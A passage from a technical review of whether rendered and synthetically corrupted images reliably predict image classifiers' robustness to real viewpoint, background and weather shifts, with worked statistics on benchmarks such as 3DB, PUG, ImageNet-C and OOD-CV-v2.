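The team also went back to eight real objects and filmed each one from around the predicted viewpoint. For seven of them, ResNet-50 misclassified at least 81% of the frames. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side. This is good evidence that the method can find real failures without an existing mesh, though eight objects are too few to estimate how often it succeeds. The team also applied the method to ten existing videos and found misleading views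 for every object, but nobody could confirm them without access to the objects.

The team's public benchmark, ImageNet-V, still depends on 3D models made by artists. It consists of 10,000 radiance-field images of 100 models from BlenderKit, an online library, and its label list covers 86 classes and no living animals. Using synthetic models made the evaluation easier to reproduce. None of the 40 classifiers tested in 2022 exceeded 50% accuracy on the benchmark, while most scored 70 to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects. The team had chosen the viewpoints to mislead ResNet-50, so the low scores reflect difficult views, not typical ones. *ViewFool* also searches one region of viewpoints per object, and *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticizes it for failing to find a diverse set of misleading viewpoints.

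Computing time kept the benchmark small. Training one radiance field took about 6.5 hours on a single graphics processor, and searching it took another 4.5. Gaussian splatting, a method from 2023, replaces the network with many soft coloured blobs that a program can draw very quickly. This removes much of the computing time, but the method still needs photographs from all around the object, and its basic form also doesn't separate the lighting from the object's surface.

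### Models from a single picture

With fewer photographs, a program has to infer more of an object's shape. Wu and colleagues measured this effect with NeuS, a surface-recovery method related to radiance fields. They scored each result by the gap between the recovered surface and the true one, in thousandths of a unit, with each object scaled to fit a box two units wide.

| Views | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 100 |
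|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 41.1 | 27.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight views. MonoSDF, which used learned depth estimates to fill in what the pictures didn't show, did worse than NeuS at every number of views from two to eight. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the test images and the depth estimator's training images.

Newer programs, several of them released in 2025 and 2026, generate a complete textured 3D model from one photograph. They could supply missing classes and provide more than one mesh per class. For example, a tester could turn photographs of fifty dogs into fifty models, without needing any dog to stay still for a scan.

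One photograph shows at most about half of an object's surface, so a program that builds a 3D model from it has to invent the rest. If a mug's handle is out of sight, the generated mug may not have one. When a classifier then fails on the view from behind, the tester can't tell whether the viewing angle or the invented surface caused the failure. The program is also likely to fill the gaps with whatever was common in its training data, so the hidden side of an unusual object may look more ordinary than it really is, which would make the test too easy. Even on the visible side, the program has to distinguish pale paint from reflections.

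Training data can shape what a generator produces, as it did with GET3D, an older model that creates objects from random numbers instead of photographs. When Wu and colleagues trained it on 100 of their categories, a group rich in fruit and vegetables dominated its output, and the model usually failed on complicated surfaces such as book covers.

Testers could use scan collections such as OmniObject3D to measure how much errors in generated 3D models affect a classifier. They could give an image-to-3D program one picture of each object, render the generated model and the scan from the same angles, and count how often the classifier's answers differ. The answers would probably differ more often as the camera moves away from the original view, which would show how far a generated object can be turned before the test becomes unreliable.

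## Do models treat renderings as they treat photographs?

A rendering test is useful only if a model treats the renderings much as it would treat photographs of the same scenes. But "photorealistic" often describes how real a picture looks to people. *PUG*, for example, calls its images photorealistic and notes that the video game and entertainment industries praise the Unreal Engine for its realism. Those industries want to convince human viewers. Leclerc and colleagues instead want 3DB to find weaknesses that the model also has in the real world and that don't depend on artefacts of the simulation.

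A rendering can look realistic to people without having the same effect on a classifier as a photograph, and the reverse is also possible. For one of 3DB's demonstrations, Leclerc and colleagues follow only 16 light paths per pixel, which leaves grain, and then apply a denoising filter. The result may look clean to a person, but its finest detail probably differs from that of a phone photograph, which has sensor noise and traces of JPEG compression. Results on ImageNet-C show that classifiers can be sensitive to such detail. In contrast, a lemon on a blank white background doesn't look like an everyday snapshot, yet ResNet-18 recognised 3DB's lemon in every such rendering.

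### What a low Fréchet distance leaves open

The usual numerical measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. A program passes a set of photographs and a set of synthetic images through Inception-v3 and records 2,048 numbers for each image from a late layer of the network. These numbers, called features, describe the image's content and appearance. The program then summarises each set by the average μ of its features and by a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With p for photographs and r for renderings,

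FID = ‖μ_p − μ_r‖² + Tr( Σ_p + Σ_r − 2(Σ_p Σ_r)^½ )

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature of spread σ, this reduces to (μ_p − μ_r)² + (σ_p − σ_r)². A value of 0 means that the two sets have the same averages and the same covariances.

A low FID between renderings and photographs is a much weaker condition than a classifier behaving the same way on both. FID ignores labels. If someone shuffled the labels of ImageNet's test photographs, the FID between the shuffled set and the original would be 0, but a classifier's measured accuracy would fall to about 0.1%. FID also compares only the averages and covariances of features, while failures often occur at extreme values. Suppose that one feature follows a bell curve in photographs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a classifier fails whenever the feature exceeds 2. It will fail on about 2.3% of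 photographs. If the feature is −1 in half the renderings and 1 in the other half, its mean and standard deviation are the same as in photographs, so the FID for this feature is 0, but the classifier never fails on the renderings.

A good test can also have a high FID. Accurate renderings of dogs on beaches should differ from ImageNet's dog photographs, because the test is meant to change the background. The right comparison would be with real photographs of dogs on beaches, which the tester lacks. FID is reasonable for choosing between two renderers that draw the same scenes, but validating a test requires comparing the model's answers on renderings and photographs of matching scenes.

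### A gap before any shift

3DB's baseline results show how much a model's accuracy on renderings can differ from its accuracy on photographs before the tester changes anything. Leclerc and colleagues rendered each object in an easy pose on a white background and compared ResNet-18's accuracy on these renderings with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. The table gives ten of the 16 objects.

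| | Renderings | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84% |
| Pitcher | 7.9% | 52% |
| Teapot | 47.8% | 80% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42% |
| Shoe | 59.2% | 82% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40% |
| Power drill | 87.5% | 40% |
| Spatula | 76.1% | 18% |

ResNet-18 was more accurate on renderings than on photographs for 11 of the 16 objects. Its average accuracy over all 16 was 69.8% on renderings and 62.8% on photographs, a difference of 7 points, but the average absolute gap for a single object was about 31 points. An overall check like the one Alcorn and colleagues ran on their vehicles could therefore hide large gaps for individual objects.

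The renderer isn't responsible for all of this, because each row compares one 3D model with 50 photographs of different objects, in varied poses and settings. The choice of 3D model also affects the result. ResNet-18's accuracy on renderings of the two drills differs by 24 points, although both drills appear to belong to the same ImageNet class, which would explain their identical 40% on photographs.

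The white background probably matters too. Only five objects did worse as renderings, and four of them (the bowl, pitcher, teapot and mug) are containers, which people usually photograph on tables and often with something inside. The mug experiment, in which the liquid changed ResNet-18's prediction, makes this explanation more plausible, though glossy ceramic surfaces could also contribute.

### Splitting a drop in two

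Write P₀ for accuracy on ordinary photographs, R₀ for accuracy on renderings of ordinary scenes and R₁ for accuracy on renderings after the shift. The drop from photographs to shifted renderings has two parts:

P₀ − R₁ = (P₀ − R₀) + (R₀ − R₁)

The difference P₀ − R₀ is the rendering part, though it also includes any change in the objects and their surroundings. The difference R₀ − R₁ is the shift part.

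Leinberger's results for the large DINOv2 separate the effect of rendering from the effect of camera angle. The model's accuracy is over 80% on ImageNet photographs, 43.8% on renderings seen from the front and 18.1% on renderings seen from above. Of the total drop of at least 62 points, at least 36 come from the switch to renderings and about 26 from the change of angle. Comparing only the photographs with the renderings seen from above would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the angle.

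Comparing renderings only with renderings removes the P₀ − R₀ term. The result is still about renderings, however. With P₁ for accuracy on photographs after the shift, its error as an estimate of the real drop is

(R₀ − R₁) − (P₀ − P₁) = (P₁ − R₁) − (P₀ − R₀)

So the estimate is right only if the gap between photographs and renderings is the same before and after the shift. If the gap changes, rendering and the shift interact.

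*PUG* makes a claim that needs this qualification. Its scenes place the same 3D animal on every background, so if a model recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the change of background must have caused the failure. That is correct for the two renderings. But the failure may need both the museum and the rendering, and the same model might recognise a real elephant in a real museum. (In *PUG*'s own experiments with models trained on the rendered animals, the rendering part is absent, because those models learn from renderings and meet only renderings in the test.)

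Rendering can produce an interaction in percentage points even when it makes every scene harder in the same way. Suppose the dog classifier recognises 90% of dogs on grass and 81% on the beach, and rendering divides its odds of being right by 9 in both settings. On grass, 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1, which become even odds, or 50%.

| | Grass | Beach | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
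| Renderings, odds divided by 9 | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Renderings, odds divided by 90 | 9% | 4.5% | 4.6 points |

The beach cuts the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.1, in all three rows, but the drop in accuracy doubles in the mildly harder renderings and halves in the much harder ones. A tester could report the change in odds instead, but that corrects the problem only if the beach changes the odds by the same factor in renderings as in photographs.

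A low baseline can also reverse a comparison between models. In Leinberger's renderings, moving the camera from the front to above lowers DINOv2's accuracy by 25.7 points and ResNet-50's by only 16.9. But ResNet-50 started at just 18.8%, so it keeps a tenth of its accuracy, while DINOv2 keeps about two fifths. The smaller drop in points therefore doesn't make ResNet-50 more robust.

3DB's test of animal-skin surfaces counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the surface was changed. This prevents failures on the original images from hiding the effect of the change, but objects that the model seldom recognises then contribute few images. The 90 to 95% fall in that test therefore mostly reflects results for objects that ResNet-18 already recognised well.

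### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

To measure the effect of rendering separately, Leclerc and colleagues photographed eight objects, including the coffee mug, in a studio room and rendered closely matching 3D models in the same positions in a virtual copy of the room. They built the copy using reference pictures for the room's shape and materials and a panoramic image for its lighting.

ResNet-18 classified renderings of each object in a range of realistic positions and orientations. For each object, the team picked five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. To rebuild a scene, they put the object in roughly the right position, then adjusted it using a phone app that showed a see-through copy of the rendering, or just its edges, over the camera's view. They took the photographs with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro.

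The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 68 of the 80 scenes (85%). If the scenes were independent, the 95% interval would run from 76 to 91%. But each of the eight objects appears in ten scenes, which share its shape, its surface and any faults in its 3D model. Even a correlation of 0.1 between scenes with the same object would make the 80 scenes equivalent to about 42 independent ones and widen the interval to between 71 and 93%.

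Some agreement would occur by chance. Because the classifier got exactly half of the chosen renderings right, unrelated results would agree 50% of the time whatever its accuracy on the photographs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that many of the failures 3DB found are real. It would be hard to explain if ResNet-18 were mostly reacting to artefacts of the renderer.

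The 85% figure could understate the quality of the renderings. Nobody can put a hammer back in exactly the same place, and a classifier that is nearly undecided may change its answer after a tiny movement. A second photograph of each rebuilt scene would have shown how often the classifier's results differ between two photographs. If they matched only 90% of the time, an 85% match between renderings and photographs would be close to the best possible. The figure could also overstate the match, because it records only whether each answer was right. If the classifier calls a bowl a helmet in the rendering and a plate in the photograph, the two results count as a match because both are wrong.

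The results also help explain the table above. The bowl and the mug were among the more reliable objects in this experiment, even though ResNet-18 recognised few of their renderings on white. This suggests that the bowl is hard to recognise, or that bowls in general are hard to recognise without food or a table. If a faulty rendering were the main reason for the bowl's 17.5%, many of its failures should disappear in the photographs. This isn't proof, because the studio scenes differ from the white ones.

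Agreement was weaker for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. Metal is hard to scan, which may explain this, and the team suggests that tuning the surfaces more carefully might help. But with only ten scenes per object, one scene changes an object's agreement rate by 10 points. Even if the true rate were 85% for every object, each would have an 18% chance of agreeing in seven scenes or fewer, so one or two of the eight would probably do so by luck. The team says a larger study is needed to confirm the pattern.

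The experiment took place in one room and varied only each object's position and orientation. It therefore supports 3DB's findings about pose much more than its findings about backgrounds, animal skins or the liquid in the mug, which the team didn't recreate. Each scene also had a single main object, and Leclerc and colleagues acknowledge that fully realistic scenes may need more than one object and a background.

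### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 85% doesn't mean that accuracy on renderings will be within 15 points of accuracy on photographs, or that agreement will be 85% in another test. Both depend on two rates. Let a be the share of successes on renderings that are also successes on photographs, and b the share of failures on renderings that are also failures on photographs. If the model fails on a share e of the renderings, then

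agreement = (1 − e)·a + e·b

In the team's balanced sample, e is 50%, so a and b must average 85% but can differ. The table shows overall agreement for three possible splits.

| Failures on renderings | a = 85%, b = 85% | a = 95%, b = 75% | a = 75%, b = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 93% | 77% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 93% |

The same 85% agreement can be less impressive when the model fails on few renderings. If it fails on 10% of them, and 85% of both its failures and its successes recur on photographs, it is right on 78% of photographs. Always predicting success would then match the photograph results 78% of the time, and kappa would be 0.46, compared with 0.70 if the model failed on half of the renderings.

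The same two rates turn failures on renderings into failures on photographs:

failures on photographs = (1 − a) + (a + b − 1)·e

If a model fails on 10% of renderings, the three splits in the table predict that it fails on 22%, 12% or 32% of photographs, so its failure rate on photographs is very uncertain. The change in that rate is more predictable because a and b add up to 170% in every split, which makes the multiplier a + b − 1 equal to 0.70. A rise of 20 points in failures on renderings therefore predicts a rise of 14 points on photographs. The simulated drop is too large because some failures on renderings don't occur on photographs, while some successes on renderings become failures on photographs.

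This correction assumes that a and b stay the same after the shift. That is a reasonable starting point when the shift rotates a mug in that studio, but much less reasonable when it changes the lighting on a metal hammer.

### Why might ImageNet accuracy fail to predict PUG scores?

*PUG* compared eleven classifiers and found no significant relationship between their accuracy on ImageNet photographs and their accuracy on rendered objects. One explanation is that the renderings test abilities that ImageNet barely tests. ImageNet mostly shows objects from ordinary angles in ordinary light, so two classifiers with equal scores there could differ greatly in how well they recognise a chair on its side. The other explanation is that some classifiers may handle computer graphics better, perhaps because their training data contained more of it. This could change their ranking even if they would all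 recognise a real overturned chair equally well.

CLIP's results fit both explanations, since it did well on most rendered factors despite its low accuracy on photographs. Its training images could have included more unusual views, more computer graphics or both.

There is a hint in the rankings that something common to all the renderings affects the scores. The five models tabulated earlier come in nearly the same order for camera yaw, object roll, size and background, with Swin first and the ViT last each time. Light is the clearest exception, with ResNet-50 second. The order might change more if the scores mainly measured separate abilities, such as coping with rotation or small objects. A shared difficulty with the renderings would produce this pattern, but so would a shared difficulty with the particular objects, or general robustness.

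An easy first step would be to score every classifier on the default scene and subtract its score on the shifted scene, which would isolate the effect of the shift. Low baselines could still distort the comparison. A decisive test would be to photograph a sample of the same objects from the same angles and in the same light, then run all the classifiers on both versions. If the renderings provide new information, classifiers that do well on a rendered overturned chair should also do well on the photographed one, even after allowing for their ImageNet accuracy. The classifiers' ranking should disappear in the photographs if it is an artefact.

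The tester would have to own the physical objects. Most of *PUG*'s online 3D models wouldn't have a matching physical object, so it would be easier to start with scanned objects, as 3DB did. The test would also need more than eleven classifiers, since even with 25, a correlation of 0.4 would only just be significant.

### Photographs and renderings in one benchmark

Some newer evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces Common-O Bench, in which a model sees two pictures and must list the objects that appear in both. Each picture contains three to seven objects, and an answer counts as correct only if the list is exactly right. About 45% of the roughly 10,500 examples use photographs that four of the researchers took with their phones. The rest use Unreal Engine renderings of digital copies of real objects.

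The renderings were generally harder than the photographs for the 13 models tested. The gap was smaller for the weaker models, but this doesn't show that they are less sensitive to rendering. PerceptionLM 3B answered only 1.04% of all examples correctly. Even if all its correct answers had been on photographs, its accuracy would have been 2.3% on photographs and zero on renderings, a gap of only 2.3 points. GPT-4o, at 35.1% overall, could have had a much larger gap. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better on either set.

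Ross and colleagues suggest that the renderings may be harder because they differ from the models' training data. But they also point out that the scenes are different. The rendered objects stand on surfaces such as green marble and aluminium, and their relative sizes can be odd, with a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A photograph of such a scene might confuse a model too. The team had people answer 100 randomly chosen examples, with 84% agreement, but that figure combines photographs and renderings. Separate figures would help show whether the rendered scenes are harder for everyone or mainly for models.

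Common-O Complex, the benchmark's harder companion, consists entirely of renderings of scenes with eight to 16 objects, and no model answered more than about 1% of its examples correctly. Going from the main benchmark to this one changes both the number of objects and the share of renderings. Comparing it with only the rendered half of the main benchmark would remove this confound.

Virtual KITTI, a driving dataset from 2016, is better designed for measuring the effect of rendering directly. Its makers recreated five real driving videos in a game engine, then rendered the copies again with other weather, light and camera angles. Researchers can therefore compare a model's performance on each original video with its performance on the matching copy. But the fog and rain exist only in the copies, so testing whether the performance gap stays the same in fog would require filming the same street,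 with the same traffic, on a foggy day.

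## Do synthetic scores predict robustness to real shifts?

A synthetic test can be useful even if it misrepresents some scenes. A developer choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour mainly needs to know whether the models that do best in artificial fog also do best in real fog. Researchers check this by scoring many models on synthetic images and on real photographs and correlating the results. The published correlations range from about zero to almost 0.9. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers correlate the models' raw scores, while others correlate only the part of the scores that performance on ordinary photographs doesn't explain.

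### Effective robustness

Good classifiers tend to do well on every test, so high accuracy on shifted images isn't by itself a sign of robustness. Taori and colleagues correct for this with a baseline. They took 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special attention to robustness, and plotted each one's accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₁, against its accuracy on a shifted set, acc₂. A line fitted to these points gives β, the accuracy to expect under the shift from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above the line:

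ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In the earlier example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy score 68% under the shift and those with 90% score 80% (both baselines are invented for illustration), the first model has an effective robustness of 7 points and the second has −4. The negative value means that the second model does worse under the shift than a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy.

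The line is straight only if accuracies are first converted to log-odds. With x for ordinary accuracy, the baseline satisfies

ln[β / (1 − β)] = a + b · ln[x / (1 − x)]

where a and b come from the fit. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where a gain of one point is a larger relative change.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a training method turns model f into f′:

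τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered slightly to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. One test uses short runs of similar video frames and counts a model as wrong if it misclassifies any frame. Adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 points higher on this test than expected from their accuracy on single frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without the training. They seemed robust only in comparison with other models that were poor at recognising single frames.

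### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 settings, which included corruptions, other synthetic shifts and several sets of unmodified images. Among the unmodified sets, ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected with ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, by Barbu and colleagues, contains photographs of household objects. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain video frames, which the models classified one at a time.

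For each set, the table gives r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy (on the log-odds scale) that ordinary accuracy explains among the standard models. It also gives the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the real images.

| Real images | Variation explained by ordinary accuracy (r²) | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
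| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Robustness to adversarial alterations was a worse predictor on all four sets, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.36.

The low correlation for ImageNetV2 is weaker evidence against corruption tests than it may seem. Ordinary accuracy already predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, which leaves very little for a corruption score to predict. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main positive outliers were only about 1 to 2 percentage points above the accuracy predicted by this trend. Some of that variation is noise, because ImageNetV2 has only 10,000 images and a measured accuracy of 70% therefore has a standard error of almost half a point. Even a good predictor would correlate weakly with differences this small and noisy.

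ObjectNet is a bigger change, and the correlation there is zero. That makes sense, since a photo of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom isn't noisy or blurred. Video frames often contain motion blur and heavy compression, which probably explains the higher correlations in the last two rows. Consistent with this, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points, although such gains didn't carry over consistently to the other real sets.

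No single synthetic shift predicted robustness on all the real datasets, but brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most on new datasets such as ObjectNet. However, training models on those two corruptions gave them little effective robustness. A corruption score may therefore help identify a robust model even if it isn't a good target for training.

Scores on a real test set also depend on how its images were chosen. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 get almost none of these right, while for stronger models each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Because the results depend so heavily on the model used to select the images, a failure to predict them is only weak evidence that corruption scores can't predict robustness to real shifts.

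### Artificial and real blur

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that gains on synthetic tests don't carry over to real images. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes and the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They compared ten models' errors on these photographs with their errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The table shows seven of the models.

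| | Error on clean images | Error on artificial blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

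DeepAugment passes each training photograph through an image-processing network whose internal computations have been randomly altered. Neither it nor AugMix uses ImageNet-C's corruptions. Training with both reduced ResNet-50's error on real blurry photographs by 7 percentage points but slightly raised its error on clean photographs, so better general recognition can't explain the improvement.

The models also rank similarly on artificial and real blur, but the error on artificial blur fell by 20 percentage points, almost three times as much as the error on real blur. A developer could use the artificial test to choose a training method but shouldn't expect the whole gain in practice. Each real-blur score is based on only 1,000 photographs and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences among the models that scored between 54.2% and 54.8% are too small to rank them.

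Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their evidence supports this for blur, but not for some of the shifts in their other datasets. One of these datasets consists of shopfronts cropped from Google Street View, which models must sort into 20 types of business. A ResNet-50 trained on shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico had an error of 27.2% on new shops from those countries and 56.7% on shops in France. AugMix reduced the error in France to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing to an older camera raised the error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, so the camera had little to do with the French result.

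Another dataset contains images of clothes that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. AugMix raised the average score under these shifts by 2.2 points, but it raised the score on ordinary images by 2.8, so the gap between the two didn't shrink.

These findings are closer to those of Taori and colleagues than the teams' argument suggests. That team also found that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other depictions of ImageNet classes. The teams disagree mostly about which real images should represent real shifts in general. ImageNetV2 is a questionable choice because much of the accuracy drop on it may come from biases in how its makers selected the photographs. Accuracy is usually 11 to 14 points lower than on ImageNet, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting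 for those biases leaves a drop of only 3.6 points.

### Artificial corruptions and real bad weather

Street scenes allow a closer comparison, because ImageNet-C's weather corruptions have real counterparts. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and scored them both on Cityscapes images with synthetic corruptions of severity 3 and on ACDC's real scenes in fog, snow, rain and darkness.

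| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted robustness to real snow well, even though it looks unlike real snow to people. Artificial fog was a much worse predictor for real fog, possibly because the corruption ignores distance. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of frost over the scene, predicted robustness to real fog better than artificial fog did. The figure for night was low because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only makes images brighter.

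The correlation estimates are imprecise because the study lists only 26 models, each a combination of architecture and backbone (the network that extracts features) trained on Cityscapes. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The correlation is therefore probably higher for snow than for fog, but the true value for fog could be anywhere from about zero to fairly strong.

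A larger problem is that these are raw scores, so the models' general quality could explain much of the correlation. The models vary widely, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that segmentation models with higher clean scores also tend to score higher on corruptions.

A partial correlation removes the influence of a third quantity. Write s for the score on synthetic corruptions, w for the score in real weather and c for the score on clean images. Then

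r(s,w given c) = [ r(s,w) − r(s,c) · r(w,c) ] / √[ (1 − r(s,c)²) · (1 − r(w,c)²) ]

The numerator subtracts the correlation that the clean score alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result. You would get the same number by fitting one line that predicts s from the clean score and another that predicts w, then correlating the models' distances from the two lines. Those distances are essentially effective robustness, apart from the conversion to log-odds.

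Suppose that synthetic and real scores each correlate 0.85 with clean scores. The partial correlation is then

(0.759 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0365 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.13

The 0.85 is an assumption, because the study did not control for clean performance. The next table shows how much the answer depends on this value.

| Assumed correlation of each score with clean performance | Average corruption and all of ACDC | Artificial and real snow |
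|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Even under the harshest assumption in the table, models that handle artificial snow better than their clean scores predict also tend to handle real snow better. But the average over all corruptions could be anything from a strong predictor to a nearly useless one. The researchers could settle the question by adding a column of clean Cityscapes scores to their analysis.

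The fog results don't fit the 0.85 assumption. If artificial-fog and real-fog scores both correlated 0.85 with clean scores, they would correlate at least 0.45 with each other, but the measured correlation is only 0.349. Unless that low figure is due to chance, at least one of the fog scores depends less on general quality than the assumption implies.

Controlling for clean error can also strengthen a correlation. Hendrycks and colleagues published clean errors for all ten models in their blur comparison, so the partial correlation can be calculated without assumptions. The correlation between errors on artificial and real blur rises from 0.87 to 0.97 after controlling for clean error, because differences in clean accuracy had obscured part of the relationship. The comparison has only ten models, eight of them ResNet-50s that differ mainly in their training, but it is much better evidence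 for artificial blur than the 0.759 is for corruptions in general.

The 0.24 from Taori and colleagues and the 0.759 for street scenes therefore don't contradict each other. The 0.24 excludes whatever ordinary accuracy can predict and concerns new photographs that aren't necessarily blurred or obscured, while the 0.759 includes the model's general quality and concerns real weather. Someone choosing a model for a snowy city could reasonably use the raw corruption scores, since they care how well the model works in snow, whatever the reason. But they would already have the clean scores, so the corruption test is worth running only if it predicts performance in snow better than they do.

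A stricter study would score every model on all 15 corruptions and all four real conditions, then compare the correlations after controlling for performance on clean images. If scores on artificial snow predicted performance in real snow much better than in real darkness, they would be measuring something specific to snow. If they predicted performance in all four conditions about equally well, they would probably be measuring a general ability to cope with degraded images.

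### Real photographs with one condition changed

All these comparisons depend on the real images, most of which differ from ordinary images in several ways at once. ObjectNet, for example, changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the overall drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, tried to find real photographs in which only one thing is unusual. They searched Google and Baidu for odd combinations such as "motorbike+batman", then discarded images that had more than one unusual feature. The benchmark covers ten categories, including cars, chairs and trains. They dropped bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough suitable pictures. For pose and shape, they also removed some training images so that the test poses and shapes would be new to the model. Labelling took about 15 minutes per image, or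 some 2,000 hours for 7,983 images.

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained normally and one trained with PixMix, which blends photographs with abstract patterns. It leaves out the benchmark's sixth condition, partial occlusion, because the team made those images by pasting animals, plants and people over the objects.

| | Ordinary | Pose | Weather | Shape | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
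| ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 76.1% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 67.6% | 65.1% |
| With PixMix | 85.3% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 69.0% | 67.9% | 66.9% |

PixMix raised accuracy by 4.1 points in unusual weather, compared with 1.4 points on ordinary photographs, but made almost no difference on unusual shapes and poses. AugMix similarly raised accuracy by 3 points in unusual weather and by at most 0.2 points on shape and pose. These results agree with those for blur and French shopfronts. Training on synthetic alterations seems to help with real changes in how clearly the scene is visible, but not with changes in the objects' shape or pose.

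Unusual poses lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by only 7.8 points, whereas Inception-v3 was about 3% accurate on Alcorn and colleagues' random 3D poses. The tests use different models, and choosing among ten categories is easier than choosing among 1,000. Photographs on the web also rarely show a bus from underneath or lying on its roof. Rendering can test poses that this benchmark lacks, but the benchmark better represents the poses that people actually photograph.

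The photographs also show that shifts can interact in real images, not only in rendered ones. An unusual background alone lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 18.8 points. If this drop simply added to the 7.8-point drop for pose, accuracy on photographs with both changes would be 57.3%. Zhao and colleagues measured 43.5%, almost 14 points lower. Some of the extra loss may have other causes, because the photographs with both changes show different objects from the photographs with only one.

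The same problem affects all of this benchmark's results to some degree. Annotators can remove a picture with an obvious second change, but they won't notice small differences in image size or compression. A search for a motorbike and Batman may also return a picture of a strange motorbike at a costume event at night. Careful filtering makes these confounding shifts less likely, but it doesn't provide the matched pairs that rendering does.

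### Photographing pictures again

A real camera can produce matched pairs by photographing pictures that already have labels. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by pointing a camera at a monitor that displayed the images. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the camera takes 27 shots of each picture in each lighting condition with manual settings, combining three levels of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), three shutter speeds and three apertures. It takes another five with automatic exposure. With the room light on and off, that makes 64 shots of each picture. The test set has 64,000 images, so it must cover 1,000 pictures.

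*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) extended the method with ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs taken under six lighting conditions. The camera photographs prints instead of a monitor, which makes the lighting much more realistic because prints, like most objects, reflect light rather than emit it.

ImageNet-ES avoids several faults of artificial corruptions. Its noise comes from a real sensor and changes with the light, and every version of a picture shows the same object. The method also needs no 3D model, so it could include the dog breeds that rendered collections lack.

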